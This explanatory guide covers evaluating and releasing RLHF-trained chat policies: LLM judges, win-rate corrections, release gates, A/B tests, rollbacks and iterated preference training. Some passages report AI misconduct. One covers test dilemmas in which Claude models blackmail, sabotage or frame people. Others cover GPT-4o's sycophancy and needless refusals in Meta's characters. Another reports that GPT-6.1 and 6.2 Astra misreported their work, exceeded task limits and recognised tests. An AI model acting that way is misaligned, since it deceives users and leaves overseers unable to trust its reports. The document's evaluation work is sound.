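When each comparison needs several thousand labels, a team may be tempted to ask a language model instead of people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labelled by experts, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

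Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can't fully explain it. If wins for each side and ties were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so the judges seem to have had much more trouble recognising ties than picking winners. This is a weakness when comparing two versions of one policy, because their answers will often be equally good.

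A judge that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, but came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. The best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with JudgeBench's labels about 96% of the time. All these results are from spring 2026, with the models' reasoning switched off, so current judges may do better.

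Many judges also favour an answer because of where it appears. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, but Qwen 3 8B chose one of them 69% of the time. Repeating the test wouldn't have exposed this, because Qwen had a near-perfect test-retest reliability of 0.992. The remedy is to run every pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was padded, and measured a strong preference for the longer answer in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), but a slight preference for the shorter one in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). The same Gemini model looked unbiased in one study and heavily biased in the other. The company can check its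 own judge for length bias by repeating the altered-reply test it ran on its preference model, this time with padded replies.

Judges can also favour answers from their own model family, though *Judging the Judges* found no uniform pattern. This bias matters less when the company compares two versions of its own policy than when it compares its policy with another provider's prompted model. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as miscalibration on particular groups of answers and corrects them afterwards. In its tests, the correction also made the judge better at predicting people's choices.

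Using several LLM judges doesn't remove errors they share. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their shared pattern differed from the human consensus. They still ranked the three systems in the same order as the annotators. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank candidates that clearly differ in quality, even when its scores for individual answers are unreliable.

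### Correcting a judge's win rate

Suppose that when people prefer the new policy's answer, the judge agrees 90% of the time, but when they prefer the old policy's answer, it agrees only 70% of the time. If the two policies are equally good, the judge will still report a win rate of 60% for the new one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with

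$$\text{true win rate} = \frac{\text{judge's win rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where *q*₁ is the 90% and *q*₀ is the 70%. Putting in 60% gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%.

The company has to estimate both rates from human labels, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the result. With 200 labels, split evenly between the two cases, the corrected win rate in this example has a margin of about 9 points. With 200 human comparisons and no judge, the margin would be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena data, where human labels alone gave a more precise answer than any of seven corrected judges, although a judge did help on an easier benchmark.

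For a simpler correction, the company has people label a random sample of the comparisons. It then takes the judge's win rate on all the comparisons and adds the people's win rate on the sample minus the judge's. If the judge's win rate is 60% on 2,000 comparisons, and on a sample of 400 it is 61% while the people's is 52%, the corrected win rate is 51%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that methods of this kind gave much narrower intervals than the formula above. Lee and colleagues object that these methods become biased when the share of wins in the labelled sample differs from the share in the test. The company can avoid this by drawing its labelled sample at random from the test and not reusing old labels.

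Even then, the judge is useful only if it agrees closely with people. At a win rate near 50%, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time barely narrows the margin of error from the 400 human labels, while one that agrees 90% of the time narrows it by up to about a third. People rarely agree with one another 90% of the time about which of two replies is better, so judges are more useful for specific questions such as "Does this reply promise a refund?"

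*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) shows how to check a judge on questions like this. Six annotators each labelled 30 answers by whether they broke a particular rule, and the judge labelled the same answers. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), about as well as they agreed with each other. The appliance company could do the same with 300 answers and two staff members.

A judge can agree closely with human labels and still be wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a judge validated against flawed human labels inherits the flaws. The validation set therefore needs some cases that staff have checked against the written rules.

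### Skills the policy has lost

None of these comparisons would reveal that the policy has become worse at something raters didn't ask about. Meta tested version 7 of its character model, the last before the public launch, on standard benchmarks:

| Test | Llama 70B baseline | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 |
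| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 39.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| Programming from descriptions (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | 94.8 | 93.1 |

Every score fell, although the team had mixed Llama's own fine-tuning data into the training to prevent this. Scores on the two programming tests fell by 19.4 and 3.1 points, a gap that makes it doubtful that the model simply lost its ability to program. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives, which can distort tests that require a rigid format. A policy trained to chat may wrap a correct program in friendly remarks that the grading software can't parse. The team should read 50 of the failed answers before deciding what went wrong.

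Meta could accept these losses because people rarely ask a social chat character to solve competition problems. A coding assistant with the same scores would fail as a product. A product can accept a loss if its users seldom need the skill, or if another part of the system supplies it, as a calculator does for arithmetic. The company should check its traffic to see whether either is true. It may not need a high MATH score, but its assistant has to work out that 40 days have passed since delivery, add up a partial refund and copy an order number correctly. A few hundred questions that test such tasks will be more informative than any public benchmark.

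The evaluation should compare each new version of the policy with the original starting model as well as the previous release. A loss of one point per version looks harmless but adds up to eight points after eight versions.

### Behaviours, safety and conversation

Meta also tracked about a dozen behaviours in every version. Simple rules measured length and counted emojis, lists and stock phrases, while a language model checked for faults such as a preachy tone and needless refusals. Raters preferred each of versions 5 and 6 to the one before, but these measurements revealed problems that the human comparisons had missed. Needless refusals on internal prompts rose above 30% in both versions, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions rose from 17.9% in version 4 to 22.2% in version 5.

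The rates depend heavily on the prompts. Instruction violations fell to 5.8% by version 8 in chats where testers mildly challenged the model, but on a broader set of prompts they were still around 16% at version 15. A team should therefore use these rates to compare versions on the same prompts, not to estimate what users will see.

Even an accurate judge can overstate the rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies promise a forbidden refund, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of both good and bad replies. It will flag 19 of the 20 bad replies and 49 harmless ones, giving a rate of 6.8% instead of the true 2%. Staff can remove the false alarms by reading only the 68 flagged replies, which makes large tests practical. The company needs large tests because distinguishing a rate of 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 replies from each model.

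For safety tests, the company should sample several responses to each prompt and count both the harmful responses and the prompts that produced at least one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published test of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

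Expert conversation comes last because it is the hardest to quantify. After finishing each version, Meta let content specialists and user researchers chat with it through an internal interface. The appliance company could ask five experienced support agents to spend an hour each with the new policy and write down anything that bothers them, before they see any of the other results. If two of them independently write that it "agrees with everything", the company should treat that as a finding and build a test for it. One of them should also keep repeating a request the policy has refused, since a customer who asks for a refund six times may get a different answer from one who asks once.

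### Tests unlike the training data

When a test exposes a problem, a team can try to fix it by training on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this. An earlier test had put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well.

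Training on plain examples of good behaviour reduced the misconduct rate on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit of other situations. Anthropic's training had improved the test result but made the test much less able to detect the underlying problem.

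In a different dataset, users faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice, so the dilemma was never the model's own. After training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, about 1/28 the size of the larger set of dilemmas, the model did equally well on the original test and better on the audit. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

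They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular trick for getting round the model's rules, but it is hard to tell whether a fault is narrow. If the appliance company trains on hundreds of refund traps, its policy may stop promising refunds but keep promising discounts, delivery dates and free repairs that the rules don't allow. Testing the policy on more refund traps, even new ones, would not reveal these other promises.

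The company therefore needs an audit that differs from the training data in more than its wording. Someone who hasn't seen the training pairs could write cases about a trade customer asking for a bulk discount, or a neighbour asking for someone else's delivery details. A few cases should be in a different format, such as a long email instead of a chat. If the policy improves on the refund traps but not on the audit, the company has probably taught it about refunds and not about keeping to the rules. The team mustn't train on the audit cases, or it will have to write another audit.

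### The gate: limits set in advance

With a dozen results in front of it, a team that wants to launch can always find several that look good. The company should write down the limits before anyone runs the tests. They might be:

| Check | The release stops if |
|---|---|
| Blind comparison with the prompted baseline, 400 conversations | The 95% interval for the win rate isn't wholly above 50% |
| Forbidden refund promises in 3,000 replies | More than 0.5%, after staff have read every flagged reply |
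| Needless refusals | The rate is more than one point above the baseline's |
| Dates, sums and order details | The score is more than two points below the starting model's |
| Public benchmarks | Any score falls by more than five points and nobody can explain why the product doesn't need it |
| Audit of unfamiliar cases | The policy breaks the rules more often than the starting model |
| Expert conversations | Two testers report the same problem and nobody has resolved it |

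The table leaves out the policy's win rate as scored by the preference model. A good win rate on this measure shouldn't count in favour of release, but an unusually high one, of the kind Meta's 65% limit was meant to catch, is a reason to check the other results more closely.

Checking many measures also produces false alarms. If the company tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of failing by luck, at least one will fail 64% of the time. The company should keep the list of blocking measures short. It should also decide beforehand to retest a narrow failure only once, on new prompts and with a larger sample, because a policy with a real problem could pass by luck if it were retested repeatedly.

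The company also needs to name one person who can stop the release. That person shouldn't run the training team or be responsible for the launch date. They need the authority to act on the testers' reports even when every number is good. Expert testers felt uneasy about OpenAI's April 2025 update, but nobody acted on their concerns. If the person releases a policy that has failed a limit, they should record which limit and why they accepted the failure, so that the next version has to meet the original limit.

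## Testing on users and deciding whether to release

The appliance company's policy has now met every limit the company set for its tests. But the company chose the test prompts and paid people to judge the answers, and none of those people were trying to fix a broken appliance of their own. Real customers bring problems nobody thought of, and they act on what the assistant tells them. So the company should try the policy with a few customers before releasing it to all of them, and decide before the trial starts what would make the company stop it.

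### From the company's own staff to every customer

Teams usually widen access in steps, because each step can reveal problems that the earlier ones couldn't:

| Step | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, in which employees use the policy for ordinary work | Faults that interrupt daily use, and habits that only grate after a week | The problems of people who don't know the products or the rules |
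| Opt-in test, in which volunteers try the policy and report back | Unexpected uses, and people's reasons for disliking an answer | The reactions of people who would never volunteer |
| Small A/B test | Average changes in whatever the company records | Rare failures, slow effects and anything the company doesn't record |
| Gradual rollout to a growing share of users | Rarer failures, and trouble under heavy load | Harm that users don't notice or don't report |

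An opt-in test can't replace an A/B test, because volunteers know they have the new model and are probably more enthusiastic about it than other customers. Giving selected customers early access can't replace one either. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to add paying subscribers over the following days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. A staged release like this limits the damage from an early fault, but comparing hand-picked organizations with everyone else can't establish the model's average effect.

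The company also needs a rollback, a prepared way to return everyone to the old model. If the company discovers a fault that every test missed, a rollback limits the harm.

### Meta's A/B tests

Meta ran an A/B test for every update to its character models and for promising changes to the training recipe. It typically gave the new model to a random 10% of traffic and compared it with the current model on another 10%. Nie and colleagues say this share balances engineering speed, risk and statistical power. After seven days, the team calculated two measures.

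Engagement breadth is the share of periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7, and someone who never opens the app scores zero. Engagement depth covers only the people who engaged. If *S*ᵢ is user *i*'s total engagement during the week, then

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

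Meta reports the lift in each measure, meaning its percentage difference from the control group. A lift of 8.8% would raise breadth from 20% to about 21.8%, not to 28.8%. A lift is a ratio of two noisy averages, so the team calculated its confidence intervals with Fieller's theorem, which allows an interval to extend further on one side than the other.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public improved both breadth and depth. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. The exception was version 12, which Meta had optimized too hard.

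Not all of the improvement came from preference training. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model. Version 10 could also send images without being asked, which, together with other changes, added 2.1%. Nie and colleagues also say that the product's overall growth wasn't entirely due to model updates.

Before the public launch, the team tested versions 2, 3 and 4 on small groups. Every lift was positive, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. The team took the consistent direction as a reason to continue. This is fair as long as it is treated as weak evidence, because three independent tests of versions that changed nothing would all come out positive one time in eight.

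Depth is easy to misread because the new model can change who counts as engaged. Suppose 200 people in the control group send 30 messages each. In the test group, another 200 do the same, and 20 people who would not have engaged with the old model send 8 messages each. Depth falls from 30 to 28 messages per engaged user, although nobody is chatting less and the total number of messages is higher. A team should therefore also compare total engagement per assigned user, including people who never engaged.

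The appliance company would instead measure something like the share of customers whose problem gets solved without help from a person. If that share is now 60%, the company needs about 9,300 customers in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 62%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 65% takes about 1,500 per arm. If each arm gets 10% of traffic, the company would need about 93,000 customers in a week to run the 62% test in that time. A smaller company has to run the test for longer or include a larger share of its customers, which exposes more of them to any fault.

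A test comparing the old and new models should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one model. Otherwise the old model might offer a customer a replacement kettle on Monday and the new one might promise her a refund on Tuesday. Even a well-run test can mislead if it lasts only a week, since people may use a new model more because it is new, and some harms take months to develop.

### Is engagement a benefit?

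People can spend more time with a product without getting more out of it. A customer who gets a clear answer about her kettle from a support assistant leaves after three messages, while one who gets vague answers may send ten.

Meta's case is harder to judge. Nie and colleagues describe the product's purpose as entertainment, social connection and well-being. If someone returns to a character because the conversations are fun, that is decent evidence of a benefit, as it would be for a game or a television series. But they might also return because they are lonely or because the character always agrees with them, and an A/B test would count those visits as successes too.

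Nie and colleagues answer partly by noting that other qualities also improved. Characters followed their instructions much better by version 8, and needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% over the project. They conclude that engagement and instruction-following need not conflict.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection. Meta's raters also corrected replies that broke a character's instructions, so the team worked on instruction-following directly and didn't get it only as a by-product of engagement. A character can also follow its instructions perfectly while a lonely user grows more dependent on it.

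GPT-4o's history shows that engagement reveals little about whether a model helps or harms its users. A devoted user would look much the same in a count of return visits either way. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, describes users who felt that the model had helped them through serious trouble. One man said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Meanwhile, doctors had linked the model to psychotic delusions, and a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. These reports don't establish that the model caused the outcomes, good or bad.

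Accounts differ on how much such counts have influenced OpenAI. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wrote that the people training model behaviour at leading laboratories did not have retention "remotely on their radar", and that longer use raises OpenAI's costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises New York Times reporting that daily and weekly return rates became the decisive measures of ChatGPT's success, and that managers overrode an internal team's warning about sycophancy in a planned update. Both accounts are second-hand, and both could be true, since the people who train a model aren't always the people who approve it.

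The appliance company can avoid much of this by measuring whether customers get the help they came for. It could count a conversation as successful if the customer doesn't contact the company again about the same problem within 14 days. That would also count customers who gave up, so someone should phone a few dozen of the customers counted as successes and ask whether their problem was solved. The company should also set limits on measures it isn't trying to improve, such as complaints and forbidden refund promises, and end the test if the new model exceeds any of these limits.

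### What a thousand clean conversations prove

Suppose staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the test and find no serious failures. The true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit for *n* clean conversations is roughly 3/*n*. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation, a failure rate of 0.3% would produce more than three million failures a week. At the same rate, a shop with 20,000 conversations a week would have 60.

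Whether 60 is acceptable depends on the failure. The company can accept giving out 60 wrong part numbers, but not telling 60 people to open a fryer that is still plugged in. A small test can't bring the limit down to one in 100,000, because staff would need to read about 300,000 conversations without finding a failure.

The calculation also assumes that readers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. If they find one failure in the 1,000 conversations, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

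Choosing which conversations to read helps a great deal when the company knows which kinds are risky. If refund disputes make up 2% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, and a policy that mishandles one dispute in ten would have a 12% chance of handling all 20 correctly. If staff instead read 1,000 disputes and find no failures, the policy probably mishandles fewer than 0.3% of disputes, which is less than 0.006% of all conversations, or 60 per million. The company still needs the random sample to find failures outside refund disputes.

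The average result of an A/B test is even less sensitive to rare harm. A new policy could be slightly more helpful in nearly every conversation but give dangerous advice in one out of 10,000. An arm of 9,300 customers with one conversation each would contain about one dangerous answer, and the average would still favour the new policy.

### Rolling out and going back

A gradual rollout finds rarer failures because it covers more conversations. With 20,000 conversations a week, the appliance company would send the new model 1,000 in a week at 5% of traffic and 5,000 in a week at 25%. A failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the week at 5% and a better than 99% chance in the week at 25%.

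A problem that reaches customers can still go unnoticed. If only one affected customer in ten complains, the chance of receiving at least one complaint in the second week is 39%. Staff should therefore keep reading conversations at every step, especially those in which a customer comes back about the same problem. Each step also has to last long enough for customers to find out that something went wrong, because a customer who expects a refund by Friday won't complain before then.

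The company has to keep the old model ready to run, along with the prompt and document search that worked with it, so that it can switch back. Restoring only the model could cause problems, because the team may have rewritten the prompt for the new one. The company should rehearse the switch on a quiet night and make sure someone can order it at the weekend. It also needs a list of the conversations the new model handled, because switching back doesn't cancel the promises customers have already received.

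A release is easiest to reverse in the first few days. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, but after a backlash it soon restored the older model for paying subscribers, as The Decoder recounts. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then some users regarded it as a friend, and that kind of attachment makes a model harder for a company to withdraw.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

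OpenAI had all of these checks except an opt-in phase when it prepared its April 2025 update. Its unusually detailed account of the process shows how a model with a serious fault can get through several of them.

OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model, which it evaluates for launch. The April candidate combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

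The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in the A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But OpenAI had also used the clicks as a reward in training the update, so a good result on them was weak evidence that the model had improved.

Some expert testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI had previously discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but hadn't asked the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well.

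OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research hadn't become part of the release process. OpenAI also overruled its expert testers. Their concerns were easier to overrule without a sycophancy test, which could have turned their vague discomfort into a number.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. It began the full rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over a day to keep the service stable.

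A slower rollout would probably have helped. If OpenAI had paused at 5%, about 25 million of its 500 million weekly users would have had the new model, enough to produce plenty of feedback. Complaints might have taken longer to reach the company, though, because they spread faster in public when everyone has the same model. Users also had no particular reason to look for a change, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

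In its first statement, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its later account, it also described changes to the release process. Someone must now explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and qualitative evidence or an imperfect measurement can be enough to block one. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, run an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

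Sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds between GPT-5's predecessor and GPT-5, according to OpenAI figures in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. That drop mostly reflects training and doesn't show whether the new release rules work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A clearer example of OpenAI refusing a release came in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October launch. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

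The model was an improvement by other measures. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says that it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the limits of a task. The appliance company could face a small version of this trade-off, because a policy that tries harder to solve a customer's problem may also be more willing to offer things it isn't authorized to.

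The decision shows that OpenAI had begun to measure honesty and obedience to limits in a way that could stop a launch, and that it was willing to give up a more capable model because of the results. It doesn't show that OpenAI would now block a model because its testers felt uneasy, since in 2026 the tests themselves gave bad results. In 2025 the numbers had looked good, and some testers had doubts.

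In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current requirements. A model moves from research in sealed-off environments to practical work by employees, then to outside users, and must pass a safety review before each move. The review considers the model together with its safeguards, since a model with wider access needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

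OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, a method borrowed from industries such as aviation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Its guidelines apply to training runs, not product launches, and it describes full safety cases as a goal OpenAI is still working towards. A product team could apply the same idea on a single page, listing its reasons for believing the release is safe enough and the test that supports each one. In April 2025, OpenAI would have had no test to list for the claim that its model doesn't flatter users.

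Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. According to its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A rule against getting worse on any measure would have blocked this model too, so evidently someone at OpenAI still has to judge how large a decline is acceptable.

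The same report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. If so, pre-release tests will rule out fewer problems than they seem to, and teams will have to rely more on slow rollouts and reading real conversations.

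### When the numbers and the experts disagree

Suppose the appliance company's A/B test shows a three-point rise in solved problems, but two experienced support agents think the new policy is "too eager to please". They can't point to a rule it has broken.

There is a reasonable case for trusting the numbers. Two agents may not react as thousands of customers would, and people who know the old model well may simply dislike change. Lambert points out that odd-feeling models are common, and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is either good or bad. He suggests that the flattering GPT-4o might even have been a better assistant for most tasks, and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If a vague objection could always stop a release, the company would lose many real improvements, and the most cautious tester would effectively decide what gets released.

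Experts are useful because they can notice things nobody has measured. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before its release. He argues that with so many, a team can easily believe the signals cover everything important. He quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is usually measuring the wrong thing. This is a useful warning, but it is unreliable as a rule because people tend to remember the anecdotes that turned out to be right.

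A rough calculation shows what an expert's unease is worth. Assume that one candidate in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. After they report unease, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 23\%$$

Most of the models that worry testers are still sound. But if a week's investigation would reliably find any fault, the delay is worthwhile whenever a faulty release would do more than about four times as much harm as waiting a week. A change that could send thousands of customers false promises probably would. The figures are invented, but a company can replace them with its own by recording how testers felt about each version and what happened after its release.

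All of this assumes that the good A/B result isn't evidence about the testers' worry. The company should check this by asking whether the numbers would have been different if the testers were right. If a policy that was too eager to please would also have raised the share of solved problems, because customers left happy with promises the company can't keep, then the three-point rise isn't evidence that the testers are wrong. OpenAI's A/B results had this weakness, because flattery could have produced them just as easily as better answers.

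The company should then spend the week on a test that could prove the agents wrong. The agents pick out the conversations that bothered them, and a colleague writes 200 new cases in which the helpful answer and the pleasing answer differ. Other staff compare the old and new policies on these cases without knowing which is which. If the new policy chooses the pleasing answer more often than the old one, the company stops the release, whatever the A/B test showed. If it doesn't, and the agents still can't say what is wrong, the company can reasonably release the new policy to 5% of traffic, with the same two agents reading the conversations and the old model ready to be switched back on.

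## Repeating the cycle with data from the live product

The appliance company has released its policy and can now learn from thousands of real conversations with it. Training the policy further against the existing preference model would be risky, because that model was trained on answers the assistant has mostly stopped giving, so its scores are no longer reliable.

### Why preference models go stale

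In the company's first pairs, raters often chose between a reply that followed the returns rules and one that broke them. The released policy nearly always follows the rules, so the useful comparisons are now between two correct replies. One reply might ask the kettle customer to post the kettle back, while the other lets her send a photo of the leak. The first pairs contain few comparisons like this, and the preference model's scores for such replies are little better than guesses.

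Anthropic's preference models had the same weakness with high-scoring answers, and Bai and colleagues dealt with it by repeating the whole cycle. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best RLHF policies so far. The team added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new preference models on the mixture, and then trained new policies. They updated the models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness.

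The final preference model predicted 74% of choices between the first model's answers, 70% between best-of-*n* answers and 67% between answers from the RLHF policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so falling accuracy alone doesn't prove that a preference model is out of date. To find out, the company can retrain the model with some of the new pairs and test both versions on the rest. When Meta did this with its December batch, accuracy rose by 12 points, so the raters' choices were predictable and the old model hadn't learned to predict them.

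Meta's Llama 2 team worked similarly in 2023. It collected comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from its latest chat models, and trained five successive versions. The third version learned only from the best answers of the second and got worse at writing rhyming verse. The team then went back to including the best answers from all earlier versions.

### What to renew in each round

| | Renew | Keep |
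|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Recent conversations with the released policy | Older prompts on topics that have become rare |
| Preference pairs | Comparisons of the released policy's answers | Old pairs whose labels still fit the rules |
| Preference model | Retrain it on old and new pairs together | The previous version, for comparison |
| Policy | Train it again from the starting model | The released version, for comparison and rollback |
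| Evaluation sets | Add a locked set of recent prompts | The original locked set |

Recent prompts matter because older conversations contain replies from an older model. Using newer prompts alone, Nie and colleagues increased engagement depth by 10.6%, nearly as much as the total gain from version 14, one of Meta's most successful updates.

Live prompts have a bias of their own, though, because they come only from people who still use the assistant. If it handles Hungarian badly, Hungarian speakers will start phoning instead, and their questions will disappear from the logs. The company should therefore add some prompts from phone calls and emails.

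Old preference pairs are usually worth keeping. Meta's December preference model, trained on every batch collected up to then, predicted 74.2% of raters' choices on September's saved conversations, slightly more than the September model's 72.5%.

### Restarting the policy

A new cycle can go back to the starting model even when the company has a better one in production. Anthropic started every RLHF policy from the same context-distilled model, and Meta's recipe for its characters began with SFT on the original Llama 3.1. Much of the progress carries over in the data, since Meta's SFT examples, for instance, included the best answers from its recent models. Bad habits can carry over the same way, as OpenAI's goblins did, so someone still has to read those examples.

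Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices over four rounds, using a small policy with 410 million parameters and the public AlpacaFarm instructions. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters and labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller preference model on those labels, ran PPO against it, and used the resulting policy to generate the next round's pairs. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

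Pooling the pairs from every round worked best. Training only on the newest pairs, or on a fixed number drawn from all the rounds, worked less well but was still much better than stopping after one round. The pooled dataset was four times as large by the last round, which probably explains much of its advantage. The simulated judge's standards also never changed, but a real company's rules do, and labels based on an old returns period would teach the preference model the wrong rule.

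Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most robust approach. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimized again in the second round, and their average score from the simulated judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. One reason is that the KL penalty measured distance from each round's starting point, so the policy could move further from the original model every round. Long training also made its answers less varied, so PPO had few different answers to learn from. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

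The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth whatever the researchers did. The models were tiny by current standards and there were no human raters, so the three-round figure may not apply to other projects. The advice to restart is easier to trust because Anthropic had already worked that way with much larger models and real raters.

### Updating after every batch

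If fresh data is so useful, why wait weeks for it? Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared three schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 choices between answers:

- Offline RLHF collected all the choices from the starting model's answers, then trained the preference model and the policy once.
- Periodic RLHF stopped after every 25,600 choices, retrained both models from their initial weights on everything collected so far, and continued with the new policy's answers.
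- Online RLHF adjusted both models a little after every 64 choices.

Periodic and online updating both did much better than offline training. A fourth method, which updated continuously and also picked which answers to compare, did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Frequent updates alone therefore don't account for the tenfold saving in data.

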